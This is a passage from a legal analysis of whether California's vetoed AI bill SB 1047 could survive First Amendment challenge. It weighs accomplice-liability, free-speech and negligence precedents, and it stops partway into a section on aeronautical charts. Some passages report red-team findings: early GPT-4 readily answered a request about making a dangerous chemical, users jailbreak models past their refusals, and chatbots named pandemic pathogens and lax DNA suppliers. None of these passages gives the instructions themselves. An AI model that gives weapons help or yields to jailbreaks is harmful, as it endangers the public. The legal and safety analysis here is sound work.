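The closest precedent for a weapons protocol is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states. In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Trevor's father, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry because he wanted to inherit the settlement of about $2 million that Trevor had received for injuries that left him severely disabled. Perry had bought *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, which Paladin sold by mail order, and he followed it closely, including its instructions for making a silencer.

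The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded several facts for the purposes of its motion. It agreed that it had meant to attract and assist criminals who wanted to know how to commit crimes, that it had intended and known that some of them would use the book to plan and carry out contract killings, and that it had assisted Perry. It still expected to win, because the book did not incite anyone to imminent violence. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*.

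The Fourth Circuit reversed. Judge Michael Luttig held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of lawbreaking, but not a step-by-step guide to murder sold in order to help murderers. He thought a jury could infer Paladin's intent even without the stipulations, from the book's declared purpose, the way Paladin marketed it and how little use it had for anyone except a killer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1999 Paladin settled with the families and stopped selling the book.

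*Rice* contradicts the claim that the First Amendment always protects instructions, and it weakens the objectors' reliance on *Brandenburg*. But it gives little support for holding a merely careless developer liable. Luttig wrote that the First Amendment might, in some contexts, forbid liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse the information, because such liability could punish or discourage innocent and useful speech. He also expected that newspapers and broadcasters would almost never face an aiding-and-abetting claim, since plaintiffs would have no evidence that they meant to help criminals.

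A case against the developer of a general-purpose model would lack the evidence of intent that counted against the publisher of *Hit Man*. The developer sells the model for writing code and answering homework questions, forbids customers to use it for weapons, and usually trains it to refuse such requests. Poor safeguards may show that the company was careless, but they are weak evidence that it wanted an attack. Tone adds that *Rice* remains controversial among First Amendment advocates, even though the defendant in that case acted with clear purpose.

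### The 1997 report and the statute on weapons information

Congress faced a similar question about bomb-making instructions. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, required the Attorney General to report on how easily people could get them and whether Congress could restrict them. In April 1997, a few months before the appeal decision in *Rice*, the Justice Department reported that anyone interested could easily get the instructions from libraries, bookshops and the internet, and that people involved in bombings had owned such manuals.

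The department concluded that the Constitution allowed Congress to punish a person who distributes the information intending it to help with a crime, or who gives it to a particular person knowing that this person plans a crime. It thought the First Amendment would prevent Congress from punishing a publisher who merely knows that some unidentified reader is likely to misuse a book. It recommended a statute limited to the first two cases, and Judge Luttig drew on the department's analysis in his *Rice* opinion.

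Congress passed such a statute in 1999, now section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. It applies to anyone who teaches or distributes information on making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, a term that includes biological agents and toxic chemicals. The offence takes two forms:

- distributing the information to anyone, with the *intent* that it be used for a federal crime of violence;
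- distributing it to a particular person, *knowing* that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors have applied the statute to online messages as well as manuals and lectures. Jarrett Smith, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, sent bomb-making instructions over the internet, some of them to an undercover FBI agent. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

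Section 842(p) helps the defenders of SB 1047 more than any court decision does, because it concerns the same kinds of weapons and expressly covers information. It has been law for more than 25 years. Anyone who believes that a state may never penalise the distribution of accurate chemical information has to explain why this statute is valid.

Carelessness alone does not violate the statute. A developer that released a model after skimpy biological testing would not have broken it, even if a stranger later used the model to make a toxin, unless someone at the company intended that result or knew what this user was planning. Defenders of SB 1047 can fairly answer that Congress was writing a crime with a 20-year sentence, while the bill would have imposed civil penalties, and civil law often requires less fault. But the Justice Department was describing what it thought the Constitution allowed,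 and the First Amendment also limits civil suits, as in *Sullivan*, so the department's concern about unidentified readers would apply to them as well.

### *Holder* and *Hansen*

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a lower mental state, is the defenders' best authority from that court. The challengers wanted to offer peaceful training to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish government, and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. They argued that the government should have to prove that they meant to further terrorism. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a person could be guilty if he knew that the group was a designated terrorist organisation or that it engaged in terrorism, even if he hoped to make it less violent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and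 makes it look more legitimate.

The statute also separated advice that imparted a specific skill or drew on specialised knowledge, which was illegal, from general knowledge, which was not. A similar distinction would suit weapons protocols, since a model is dangerous for the expert help it gives, not for repeating facts from a school textbook.

Roberts limited the decision in *Holder*, however. The ban covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist, and he said the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would survive, even if that speech benefited terrorists. He also gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive on foreign affairs, and California's legislature would have trouble claiming the same deference. An AI company that sells access to the public does not coordinate with a terrorist who signs up under a false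 name, though *Holder* would easily apply if the company knew who he was.

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court again focused on intent. Helaman Hansen had persuaded more than 450 immigrants that they could become American citizens by being adopted as adults, which was untrue, and had collected nearly $2 million from them. A jury convicted him of encouraging or inducing people to stay in the country unlawfully. The Ninth Circuit threw out those convictions, reasoning that the words "encourages or induces" also covered much ordinary speech, such as telling a grandmother that she should stay.

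The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "encourages or induces" as established criminal-law terms for soliciting or facilitating a crime, both of which require an intent to bring it about. On that reading the statute covered little protected speech, because speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is not protected. Barrett could read the statute this way because its wording was ambiguous. A court could not have read an intent requirement into SB 1047, because its final text plainly set a reasonable-care standard.

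### Information with lawful uses

These cases leave out the most difficult situation, in which the same words help both a criminal and many law-abiding people. Volokh's "Crime-Facilitating Speech" (*Stanford Law Review*, 2005) gives the fullest account of it. The term covers any communication that, intentionally or not, gives people information that makes a crime or other harm easier to commit. His examples include chemistry textbooks that explain explosives, newspaper articles that expose a weakness in airport security, and websites that name witnesses to a crime.

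Nearly all such information is dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and criminal uses. People read about bombs to write novels, dig quarries, protect buildings or argue about whether the government is doing enough. A law that keeps the information from criminals also keeps it from these readers. The problem is worse for an AI company than for a publisher of murder manuals, because a protocol for growing a pathogen may be exactly what a vaccine researcher needs.

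Courts have usually dealt with the problem by requiring intent, and Volokh doubted that this works. Two people who post identical instructions do the same harm whatever each intended, so an intent rule can let dangerous information through. Intent is also hard to prove, and a jury may find it in a speaker whose politics it dislikes. An innocent author who knows that jurors might misjudge her motives may decide not to publish.

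Volokh proposed that the First Amendment should not protect crime-facilitating speech in three situations: when a speaker gives it to a few people he knows are likely to use it for crime, when it has almost no lawful use, and when it can facilitate an extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Only the third would greatly help SB 1047's defence, because it depends on the size of the harm and would apply even to widely published information with real scientific value. The bill's weapons item covered much the same harms.

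A scholar's proposal is not a holding, but one old decision is similar. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a political magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He disliked restraining the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it was enough that the publisher had "reason to believe" that the information would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign country an advantage. The government did not have to show that the magazine wanted to help anyone build a bomb.

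"Reason to believe" is much closer to negligence than to intent, so *The Progressive* is the nearest thing to a precedent for SB 1047's standard of fault. It is weak support, though, because no higher court reviewed the trial judge's reasoning. He issued only a preliminary order, and the government dropped the case during the appeal because other people had published similar information. Defenders can cite the case to show that courts may relax their usual rules when the possible harm is enormous, but not as settled law.

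### Suppliers who fail to stop misuse

The defendants discussed so far had all said something to somebody. The usual complaint against an AI company, though, is that it supplied a powerful tool to everyone and didn't do enough to keep criminals from misusing it. The Supreme Court has considered three such complaints since 2023, about social media, guns and internet access, and the plaintiffs lost each time.

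In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of one of the 39 people killed by a gunman from the terrorist group ISIS at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under a federal statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies knew that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but failed to remove enough of its accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS like any of their billions of other users and had at most stood by.

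Justice Clarence Thomas did allow that someone might be liable for supplying routine services in an unusual way, or for selling a terrorist group goods so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. A model that can design a pathogen might count as such a dangerous good. But Thomas was describing a sale to a terrorist group, and AI companies rarely know when they are selling to one.

The claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) was closer to SB 1047. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, mainly alleging that they had failed to take "reasonable care" to prevent trafficking of their guns through American dealers to drug cartels. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gun makers for crimes committed with their guns. To get around it, Mexico had to allege that the manufacturers had knowingly violated a gun law, so it accused them of aiding and abetting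 the dealers' illegal sales.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that an aider must take part in a crime as something he wishes to bring about. She accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling illegally and could have done more to identify them and cut them off, but she held that this was indifference rather than assistance. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Volokh, who had written a lot about when speakers should be held responsible for other people's crimes, wrote that he thought the opinion was correct.

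Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It gave him discounts on his largest orders, pressed him to buy more, and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld its conviction. An AI company would resemble this pharmacy if it offered a customer special help with pathogens after the police had told it about him. Releasing a model to the public, even carelessly, is much more like selling guns to distributors.

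*Smith & Wesson* shows how much aiding and abetting differs from failing to take reasonable care. Mexico's own theory was a failure to take reasonable care, and it turned to aiding and abetting only because the 2005 law blocked the simpler claim. No federal law gives AI developers the same immunity, so a state can require reasonable care of them without treating them as accomplices. Kagan also wrote that a failure to act rarely counts as aiding without an "independent duty to act". SB 1047 would have created such a duty, but a developer who breached it would still have been an accomplice only if it intended to help.

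California's accomplice rule for civil cases doesn't help this defence either. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court considered claims that banks had helped insiders loot a group of companies. The court required proof that a bank actually knew of the specific wrong it was assisting, and a general suspicion of wrongdoing was not enough. A victim who sued an AI company in California as an accomplice would have to meet this test.

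### What *Cox v. Sony* adds

The Court heard *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* in December 2025 and decided it on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, because it kept serving customers whose connections people were using to pirate music. A company working for the labels had sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices in about two years. Over the period of the claim, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

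All nine justices ruled for Cox. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service "tailored" to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. Tyler Ochoa, a law professor, noted in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected an older test of "knowledge plus material contribution". SB 1047 would have required less than that test, since it required material contribution but not knowledge.

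*Cox* bears on the analogy but not on whether the bill was constitutional. The Court interpreted the Copyright Act and made no First Amendment ruling, just as it interpreted federal statutes in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. The majority also noted that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and it was reluctant to extend such liability without direction from Congress, whereas SB 1047 was an express statement from a legislature. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, suggested that the decision could matter for generative AI services, and in copyright cases it probably will.

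Its reasoning does make the accomplice comparison harder. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so it isn't tailored to weapons work. Thomas also counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged piracy, although the record companies considered these efforts weak. An AI company could likewise point to its usage policy and its refusals, even if they didn't work well.

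Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability in copyright cases, and she explained when a court can infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who gives a person a gun, certain that they will shoot somebody with it, can be liable for the shooting even if he would rather it didn't happen. Cox knew only that someone on a given connection had infringed, not whether it was the subscriber, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

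An AI company can know much more than Cox did. When it runs the model on its own servers, the user may type out his plan, automatic filters may flag it, and an employee may read it. If the company then leaves the account open and the model keeps helping, the company resembles the man who hands over the gun. Such knowledge is likely to matter in the current suits over shootings in which the attacker had used a chatbot. It could also bring the company within section 842(p), where knowledge of one recipient's plan is enough. Because of that section alone, the *Cox* majority's rule can't apply to all kinds of help with wrongdoing. A company that publishes its model's weights can't observe its users in this way, so it is more like a gun maker whose products reach criminals through several intermediaries.

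The table sets the authorities side by side.

| Authority | What the defendant provided | Mental state at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Giboney* (1949) | Picketing to make a wholesaler join an illegal boycott | Purpose of causing the violation | Injunction stands |
| *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) | A manual for contract killers | Intent to help criminals, accepted for the motion | Suit may proceed; later settlement |
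| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) (1999) | Information on explosives and weapons of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a violent crime, or knowledge of a particular recipient's plan | A crime, up to 20 years |
| *Holder* (2010) | Training and advice for terrorist groups | Knowledge of what the group is | Ban stands |
| *Hansen* (2023) | Encouragement to stay in the country unlawfully | Intent, which the Court read into the statute | Statute stands |
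| *Taamneh* (2023) | Social media platforms | General knowledge of misuse | No liability |
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Guns | General knowledge of misuse | No liability |
| *Cox* (2026) | Internet access | Knowledge that certain connections were used to infringe | No liability |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | An AI model | Failure to take reasonable care | No court ruling |

### Whose intent?

Another difficulty with the chemist comparison is that nobody at the AI company took part in the conversation. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examined speech integral to criminal conduct as one of three areas of law under which AI output might create liability, and found many roadblocks in all three. They stressed that AI systems do not act consciously or with purpose. Suppose a user tells a model that he wants to poison a reservoir, and it explains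 how. A human who gave the same answer would be an accomplice, but the model can't be one, and its developer may not learn of the exchange until the police get in touch.

A developer usually does know that its model can give such answers. Henderson and colleagues described red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output before its release. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of GPT-4 readily responded to a request about making a dangerous chemical at home from basic kitchen supplies. A company that released a model in that condition would know that somebody might misuse it, and with enough users, misuse might be nearly certain. But the gun makers also knew that some dealers were breaking the law, and the Court required more than that. Ignoring such test results is strong evidence that a company was negligent, but not that it joined in a crime.

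Tone draws the same conclusion for AI companies in general. He thinks plaintiffs who complain that a developer did too little to prevent harm are describing what the Court in *Taamneh* called "passive nonfeasance", which by definition isn't aiding and abetting.

SB 1047 addressed the lack of a human offender only in its item on autonomous conduct. The test there was whether the same conduct by a human would be a crime, so nobody had to show that the model or the company had a guilty mind. Legislators could have written a similar clause for advice, covering answers that would make a human adviser an accomplice. That would have brought the bill much closer to the law of aiding, though the developer's own fault would still have been carelessness.

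### What is left of the analogy

Defenders can reply that this is a different objection. The original one was that a state may not impose liability for providing information, and *Rice*, *Holder* and section 842(p) show that it may, even when the information is true and the person providing it neither builds the weapon nor carries out the attack. On this view, the cases establish that the state can regulate speech that helps someone commit a violent crime. They don't settle how careless or deliberate the speaker has to be, because none of them involved mere carelessness. Defamation law also treats these as separate questions. Courts first decide that a false statement about someone falls outside full protection, then decide how much fault the plaintiff must prove. When the plaintiff is a private individual, negligence is sometimes enough.

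The reply is partly right. It refutes the claim that *Brandenburg* protects every speaker who stops short of incitement, and it gives the state a strong interest to rely on. But defamation is a poor model, because a court can identify a false and damaging statement by reading it and checking the facts, and it can't identify criminal assistance that way. A criminologist could hand out *Hit Man* in a seminar, and the chemist's explanation would be lawful in a lecture. Such words become part of a crime mostly because of the speaker's intent or knowledge, so speech without either may not count as criminal assistance. The exception would be information so dangerous that its lawful uses hardly matter. Volokh proposes this exception for nuclear and biological attacks, and *The Progressive* supports it on a generous reading. A complete protocol for a pandemic pathogen might qualify, but an explanation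 that gives a competent chemist modest help probably wouldn't.

Defenders' second answer is that SB 1047 never made developers accomplices. The Attorney General would have sued a company for breaching its own duty to test and secure its model. In *Smith & Wesson*, Justice Jackson wrote separately that Congress had left gun makers open to suits based on duties "that the People, rather than the courts, had chosen to impose". SB 1047's duties would have come from elected legislators, so the refusals to impose liability in *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* would not have stood in its way. This is a good answer to anyone who cites those cases against the bill, but defenders who use it give up the comparison with the chemist, since a duty to be careful applies even to people who have no part in a crime.

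The analogy to aiding a crime therefore holds for a company that wants to help an attacker, or that keeps helping a particular user after learning what he plans. Federal law already covers much of that conduct, so SB 1047 was hardly needed for it. The bill targeted a company that tests too little, releases its model and later learns that a stranger used it to kill thousands of people. A prosecutor could not charge that company as an accomplice, so the Attorney General would have had to defend a penalty by comparing the company to a careless manufacturer.

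## The second defence: negligence and product safety

A company that sells a space heater without checking whether it overheats can be held liable for the fires it causes, and that liability doesn't restrict the company's speech. Defenders of SB 1047 say the bill would likewise have penalised AI developers for careless releases, not for speech. Developers would have had to test a powerful model, protect it from theft and install safeguards before releasing it, but they could have built models that expressed any opinion.

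The defence holds that a model's output is not any person's speech, so under the First Amendment courts should review safety rules for models fairly leniently. It also holds that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law, and that the bill only made this duty explicit.

### Whose speech is it?

Salib and colleagues, who reviewed the bill's spring text, made the constitutional claim in answer to two objections. The first was that a model's weights are code, and code is speech. They replied that, under the Supreme Court's test, conduct is expressive only if a person intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. They argued that weights fail both parts because a training run produces them and even leading experts needed months to begin interpreting the weights of one medium-sized model.

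The second objection was that a model's answers are speech. Salib and colleagues replied that developers design general models to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company knows or believes. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, or name Paul as the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI would disagree. Salib and colleagues still thought a law against AI criticism of the government would be unconstitutional. They saw a general model as a tool that people use to compose and refine what they want to say. In their view, the First Amendment protects such tools, but less than it protects speech.

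Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, worked this out at length. He was also an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored the bill. He considered everyone who might claim a model's words as their own:

- The developer. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, makes the game's scenes carry his message. The developer of a general model has no message and wants it to answer any question.
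- The user, who asks because he wants something other than his own thoughts.
- The model itself, which has no constitutional rights, just as a foreigner living abroad has none.
- The company. The Supreme Court derives a corporation's speech rights from those of the people in it, so a company cannot claim a right that none of its people have.

Others have reached the same conclusion by different arguments. A later Lawfare survey of the "no-speech position" covered Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who stress that no human knows what a model's output will be as the model generates it, and David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison, who argue that models have no intent to communicate.

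Volokh disagreed about developers. Companies choose the training data, adjust the model with human feedback and decide what it should refuse, and he compared this to a newspaper's owners hiring reporters and setting editorial policy. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, argued that the link between current chatbots and human speech "remains unbroken", and wanted judges to look at evidence such as how much of the training data was written by people. But Volokh also noted that four Supreme Court justices had wondered in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a platform's moderation decisions are still expressive when the platform leaves them to an AI.

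Volokh's comparison with a newspaper works well for a model's tone, politics and refusals, which companies shape deliberately, but not for the output that SB 1047 mainly targeted. A developer that has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve gas can't easily claim that a nerve-gas recipe was its own message. For such output, Salib's argument about developers seems right, and the main remaining First Amendment interest is the users'.

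### What users can claim

Salib accepted that Americans have a right to hear speech even when the speaker has no rights, but thought this right was weak. He relied mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a law aimed at advocates of communism. The Supreme Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government gave a legitimate reason. Salib reasoned that if the state can keep out a speaker because of his politics, it can surely keep a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

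Sunstein had read *Kleindienst* as a decision about immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government. Salib answered with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a case unrelated to immigration, in which the Court let California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. But courts also defer to prison officials, so the two cases are weak support for a general rule about what Americans may read at home.

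*Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Court protected Americans who wanted foreign communist mail, seems closer to a person typing a question into a chatbot. Salib distinguished it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, since the addressee had to ask for the mail in writing. That was part of the Court's concern, but the Court also spoke broadly of the addressee's freedom to receive ideas. A court would probably give users more protection than Salib did. He also suggested that courts treat models as tools for speech and apply intermediate scrutiny. That position is easier to defend, and he and his colleagues mostly relied on it.

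### The bill under intermediate scrutiny

The usual version of intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, the draft-card case. The government may burden expression while regulating something else if it meets four conditions:

1. The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
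4. The burden on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest.

The fourth condition is less strict than it sounds, because the Court has since held that the government need not choose the least restrictive method.

The leading application to software is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted on its website a program, DeCSS, that removes copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed with Corley that the code was speech, because programmers can read it and learn from it. But it held that the law targeted what the program did to a disc rather than the information it conveyed to a reader, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program.

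*Corley* is good authority that California could restrict the release of a model's weights. People can read DeCSS's source code, but almost nobody can learn anything from reading a trillion numbers. Salib and colleagues made this point, arguing that the bill regulated weights because of what they do and that courts had repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code.

California could have met the first two conditions without much trouble. Protecting the public from mass death is an ordinary use of state power, and the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller interests as substantial, including preventing petty crime. The state would also have needed evidence that the danger was real. Salib conceded in 2024 that no existing AI system was likely to cause large-scale destruction on its own. He relied partly on an experiment in which, within an hour, chatbots named four pandemic pathogens,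 explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA and identified companies likely to supply the DNA without checking the order. A court would have considered the evidence as it stood when the Attorney General sued, and the bill was written for larger models than those of 2024.

The defence is most doubtful on the third condition. If a model had broken into a water company's computers by itself, the state's interest would have had nothing to do with expression, and *Corley* would fit exactly. But if the model had explained to a user how to grow a pathogen, *Corley* would help the objectors. The judges contrasted code with a blueprint or a recipe, which has no effect until a person understands it, decides to use it and acts, and the same is true of a laboratory protocol.

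DeCSS also unlocked films, which are speech, but the studios would have had the same complaint whatever the films contained. The Attorney General would be objecting to the protocol because of its content. That is close to *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court refused to use the *O'Brien* test because the challengers would have broken the law by communicating a message.

Salib admitted that safety rules refer to content, since nobody can tell whether an output is an attempt to hack a power plant without reading it. He argued that this doesn't matter, citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). Renton, a city in Washington State, had used zoning to keep adult cinemas away from homes, churches, parks and schools. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, even though the rule depended on what the cinemas showed, because the city's purpose was to prevent crime and other effects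 on the neighbourhood. Salib reasoned that a rule against weapons instructions is likewise meant to prevent deaths from disease, not to suppress an idea.

There are two problems with relying on *Renton*. The city worried about crime around the cinemas, not about viewers using what they had learned from the films, whereas a weapons protocol causes harm when a reader follows it. And in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a case about a town's sign rules, the Court held that a law that sorts speech by subject on its face gets strict scrutiny even if the government's reasons are innocent. SB 1047 might have avoided *Reed*, because it defined developers' duties by the harms they had to prevent and not by subject. *Holder* would have been harder to avoid, because the Court there looked at how the law applied to the particular challengers.

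Defenders can draw some help from a more recent decision, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The law depended on content, but the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because a state may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. Defenders could argue that a state may likewise keep weapons instructions from attackers, and that the inconvenience to honest chemists is incidental. But courts had long held that children have no right to that material, whereas no court has held that accurate information about chemistry loses its protection whenever the reader turns out to be an attacker.

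The fourth condition is about how well the bill fitted its purpose, and the final August text was in some ways easier to defend than the spring version Salib and colleagues reviewed. They thought the spring version was narrow enough, but said a court might strike down rules under which California rejected every safety certificate unread or set a standard nobody could meet. The final text required reasonable care, so a court could have considered whether a precaution was practical.

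The duties also covered only very large harms, and the public-information exclusion removed some of the cases in which a penalty would have done the least good. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that other such cases remained, because some public information is beyond an ordinary person's reach.

Salib and colleagues accepted that the bill might keep some models off the market, because nobody then knew how to reliably stop users from getting round a model's safeguards. They compared this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though protesters can't burn effigies until it rains. The comparison works well for releasing weights but less well for a model's answers, because a fire ban applies to every fire, while a safeguard against weapons questions applies to particular subjects.

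In his article, Salib also explained why safeguards have to cover more than the most dangerous answers. Users quickly find ways to "jailbreak" a model, tricking it into giving answers its developer trained it to refuse. He therefore wanted rules with a margin of safety, under which a model's willingness to explain tear gas or rat poison would also have legal consequences. He thought such a margin might cause the rules to fail strict scrutiny, but that a small one would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. SB 1047 did not specify a margin, so each developer would have had to choose its own, depending on how much it feared a lawsuit.

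### Did developers already owe this care?

Brookings argued that reasonable care "already applies to AI developers through existing tort law", so the bill "largely clarifies" what that care means for developers of the largest models. It thought the August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" had probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care. It also said the bill would have affected open-weight releases only where tort law did not already impose a similar standard.

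Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reached a similar conclusion in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer published by the research organisation RAND in August 2024. They thought developers who took inadequate precautions already faced serious legal risk, particularly if they ignored the industry's best safety practices. But they found considerable uncertainty about how courts would treat harm caused by third parties misusing a model, and expected states to differ. That uncertainty affects most of what SB 1047 covered, since three of its four categories of harm could involve a human attacker.

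California has made a duty of this kind explicit before. In 1993 a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower, and victims and their families sued Navegar, which had made two of his guns, for negligently selling such weapons to the public. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the state's Supreme Court ruled for the company because a 1983 statute barred the suit. Legislators repealed that statute the next year. They also amended the Civil Code section on ordinary care to make clear that the duty covers the design, distribution and marketing of guns. The committee analysis of SB 1047 lists that section as existing law. The comparison suggests that California regards a manufacturer's carelessness about criminal misuse of its products as ordinary negligence. It doesn't help with the First Amendment question, though, because guns are not speech.

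In 2025 California also passed *AB 316*, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Support and Co-Sponsorship of AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a letter to legislators from the Children's Advocacy Institute, compares such defendants to a dog's owner, who can't escape a negligence suit by blaming the dog. It says the measure would leave AI companies "equally responsible or not responsible" as the makers of any other machine. The Institute was advocating for the bill, but its description matches the wording. AB 316 removes a defence without creating a duty, so a victim still has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it.

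SB 1047 would have added more to existing law than its defenders sometimes suggest. Under ordinary tort law, somebody usually has to be hurt before a court will award damages, and the victim has to find a lawyer and prove the case. SB 1047 would have let the state sue, sometimes before any injury, and would have imposed fines and required audits and reporting. Salib thought such rules necessary because the threat of damages can't adequately deter a company from risking a pandemic, whose losses would far exceed what the company could pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that courts could adapt tort law to deal with this problem.

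A long-standing legal duty can still be unconstitutional, as *New York Times v. Sullivan* showed for libel. Judges have also often refused to recognise a duty of care when the harm comes from words.

### Careless words in California

*Weirum v. RKO General*, in which a radio station's contest led to a fatal crash, is the best California authority for a duty of care. The court's reasoning on duty matters here as much as its brief rejection of the First Amendment defence. It distinguished creating a danger from failing to rescue someone from a danger that others created. People rarely have a duty to rescue strangers, but the station had created the danger by getting teenagers to race. The listeners' recklessness did not excuse the station, because the station should have foreseen it.

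Under *Weirum*, releasing a model would count as an act that creates a risk, which puts SB 1047's main duty on the favourable side of this line. A developer could respond that an attacker's deliberate crime is very different from a teenager's speeding, but the bill would have required the developer to assess the risk of exactly that kind of crime in advance.

California's courts have also refused to extend *Weirum*. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), NBC had shown a film in which inmates of a girls' institution sexually assault another girl with an object. A few days later, a group of young people attacked a nine-year-old in a similar way, and she sued NBC for negligence. She had not chosen to watch the film or relied on it, so she was in the same position as the victim of an attack with a pathogen. The appeals court ruled for NBC because she could not show incitement. It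 feared that broadcasters would censor themselves if they could be sued for negligence. It distinguished *Weirum* because the station in that case had urged its listeners to do something dangerous.

A model's instructions for culturing a pathogen do not urge anyone to release it, so a victim's negligence suit would fail if *Olivia N.* governed. That would also defeat the claim that SB 1047 merely restated existing law, at least for weapons instructions. But the film in *Olivia N.* was a drama that taught viewers nothing they needed to know to commit the assault, and a court might treat expert technical help differently.

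Henderson and colleagues pointed to another California decision that favours liability, *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). School districts had given a former administrator glowing references, although they allegedly knew of complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and he assaulted a student there. The state's Supreme Court allowed her to sue over the references, though she had never seen them. It held that someone who writes a reference must not misrepresent the facts if doing so creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. So California sometimes holds people liable when their careless words lead someone to harm a stranger. But those references were misleading, whereas a weapons protocol is dangerous because it is accurate.

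Henderson and colleagues thought a company could conceivably be liable for negligently designing its software, but noted that even negligence is hard to prove against AI systems. Volokh was more doubtful about liability for negligently distributing accurate information that criminals misuse, which he thought "unlikely" given lower courts' scepticism in comparable cases. He did accept design negligence as a workable test for some AI defamation.

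### Charts and compasses

Courts have been reluctant to apply strict liability to information. The main exception is aeronautical charts, whose makers courts have held strictly liable. Henderson and colleagues called these charts the only exception.

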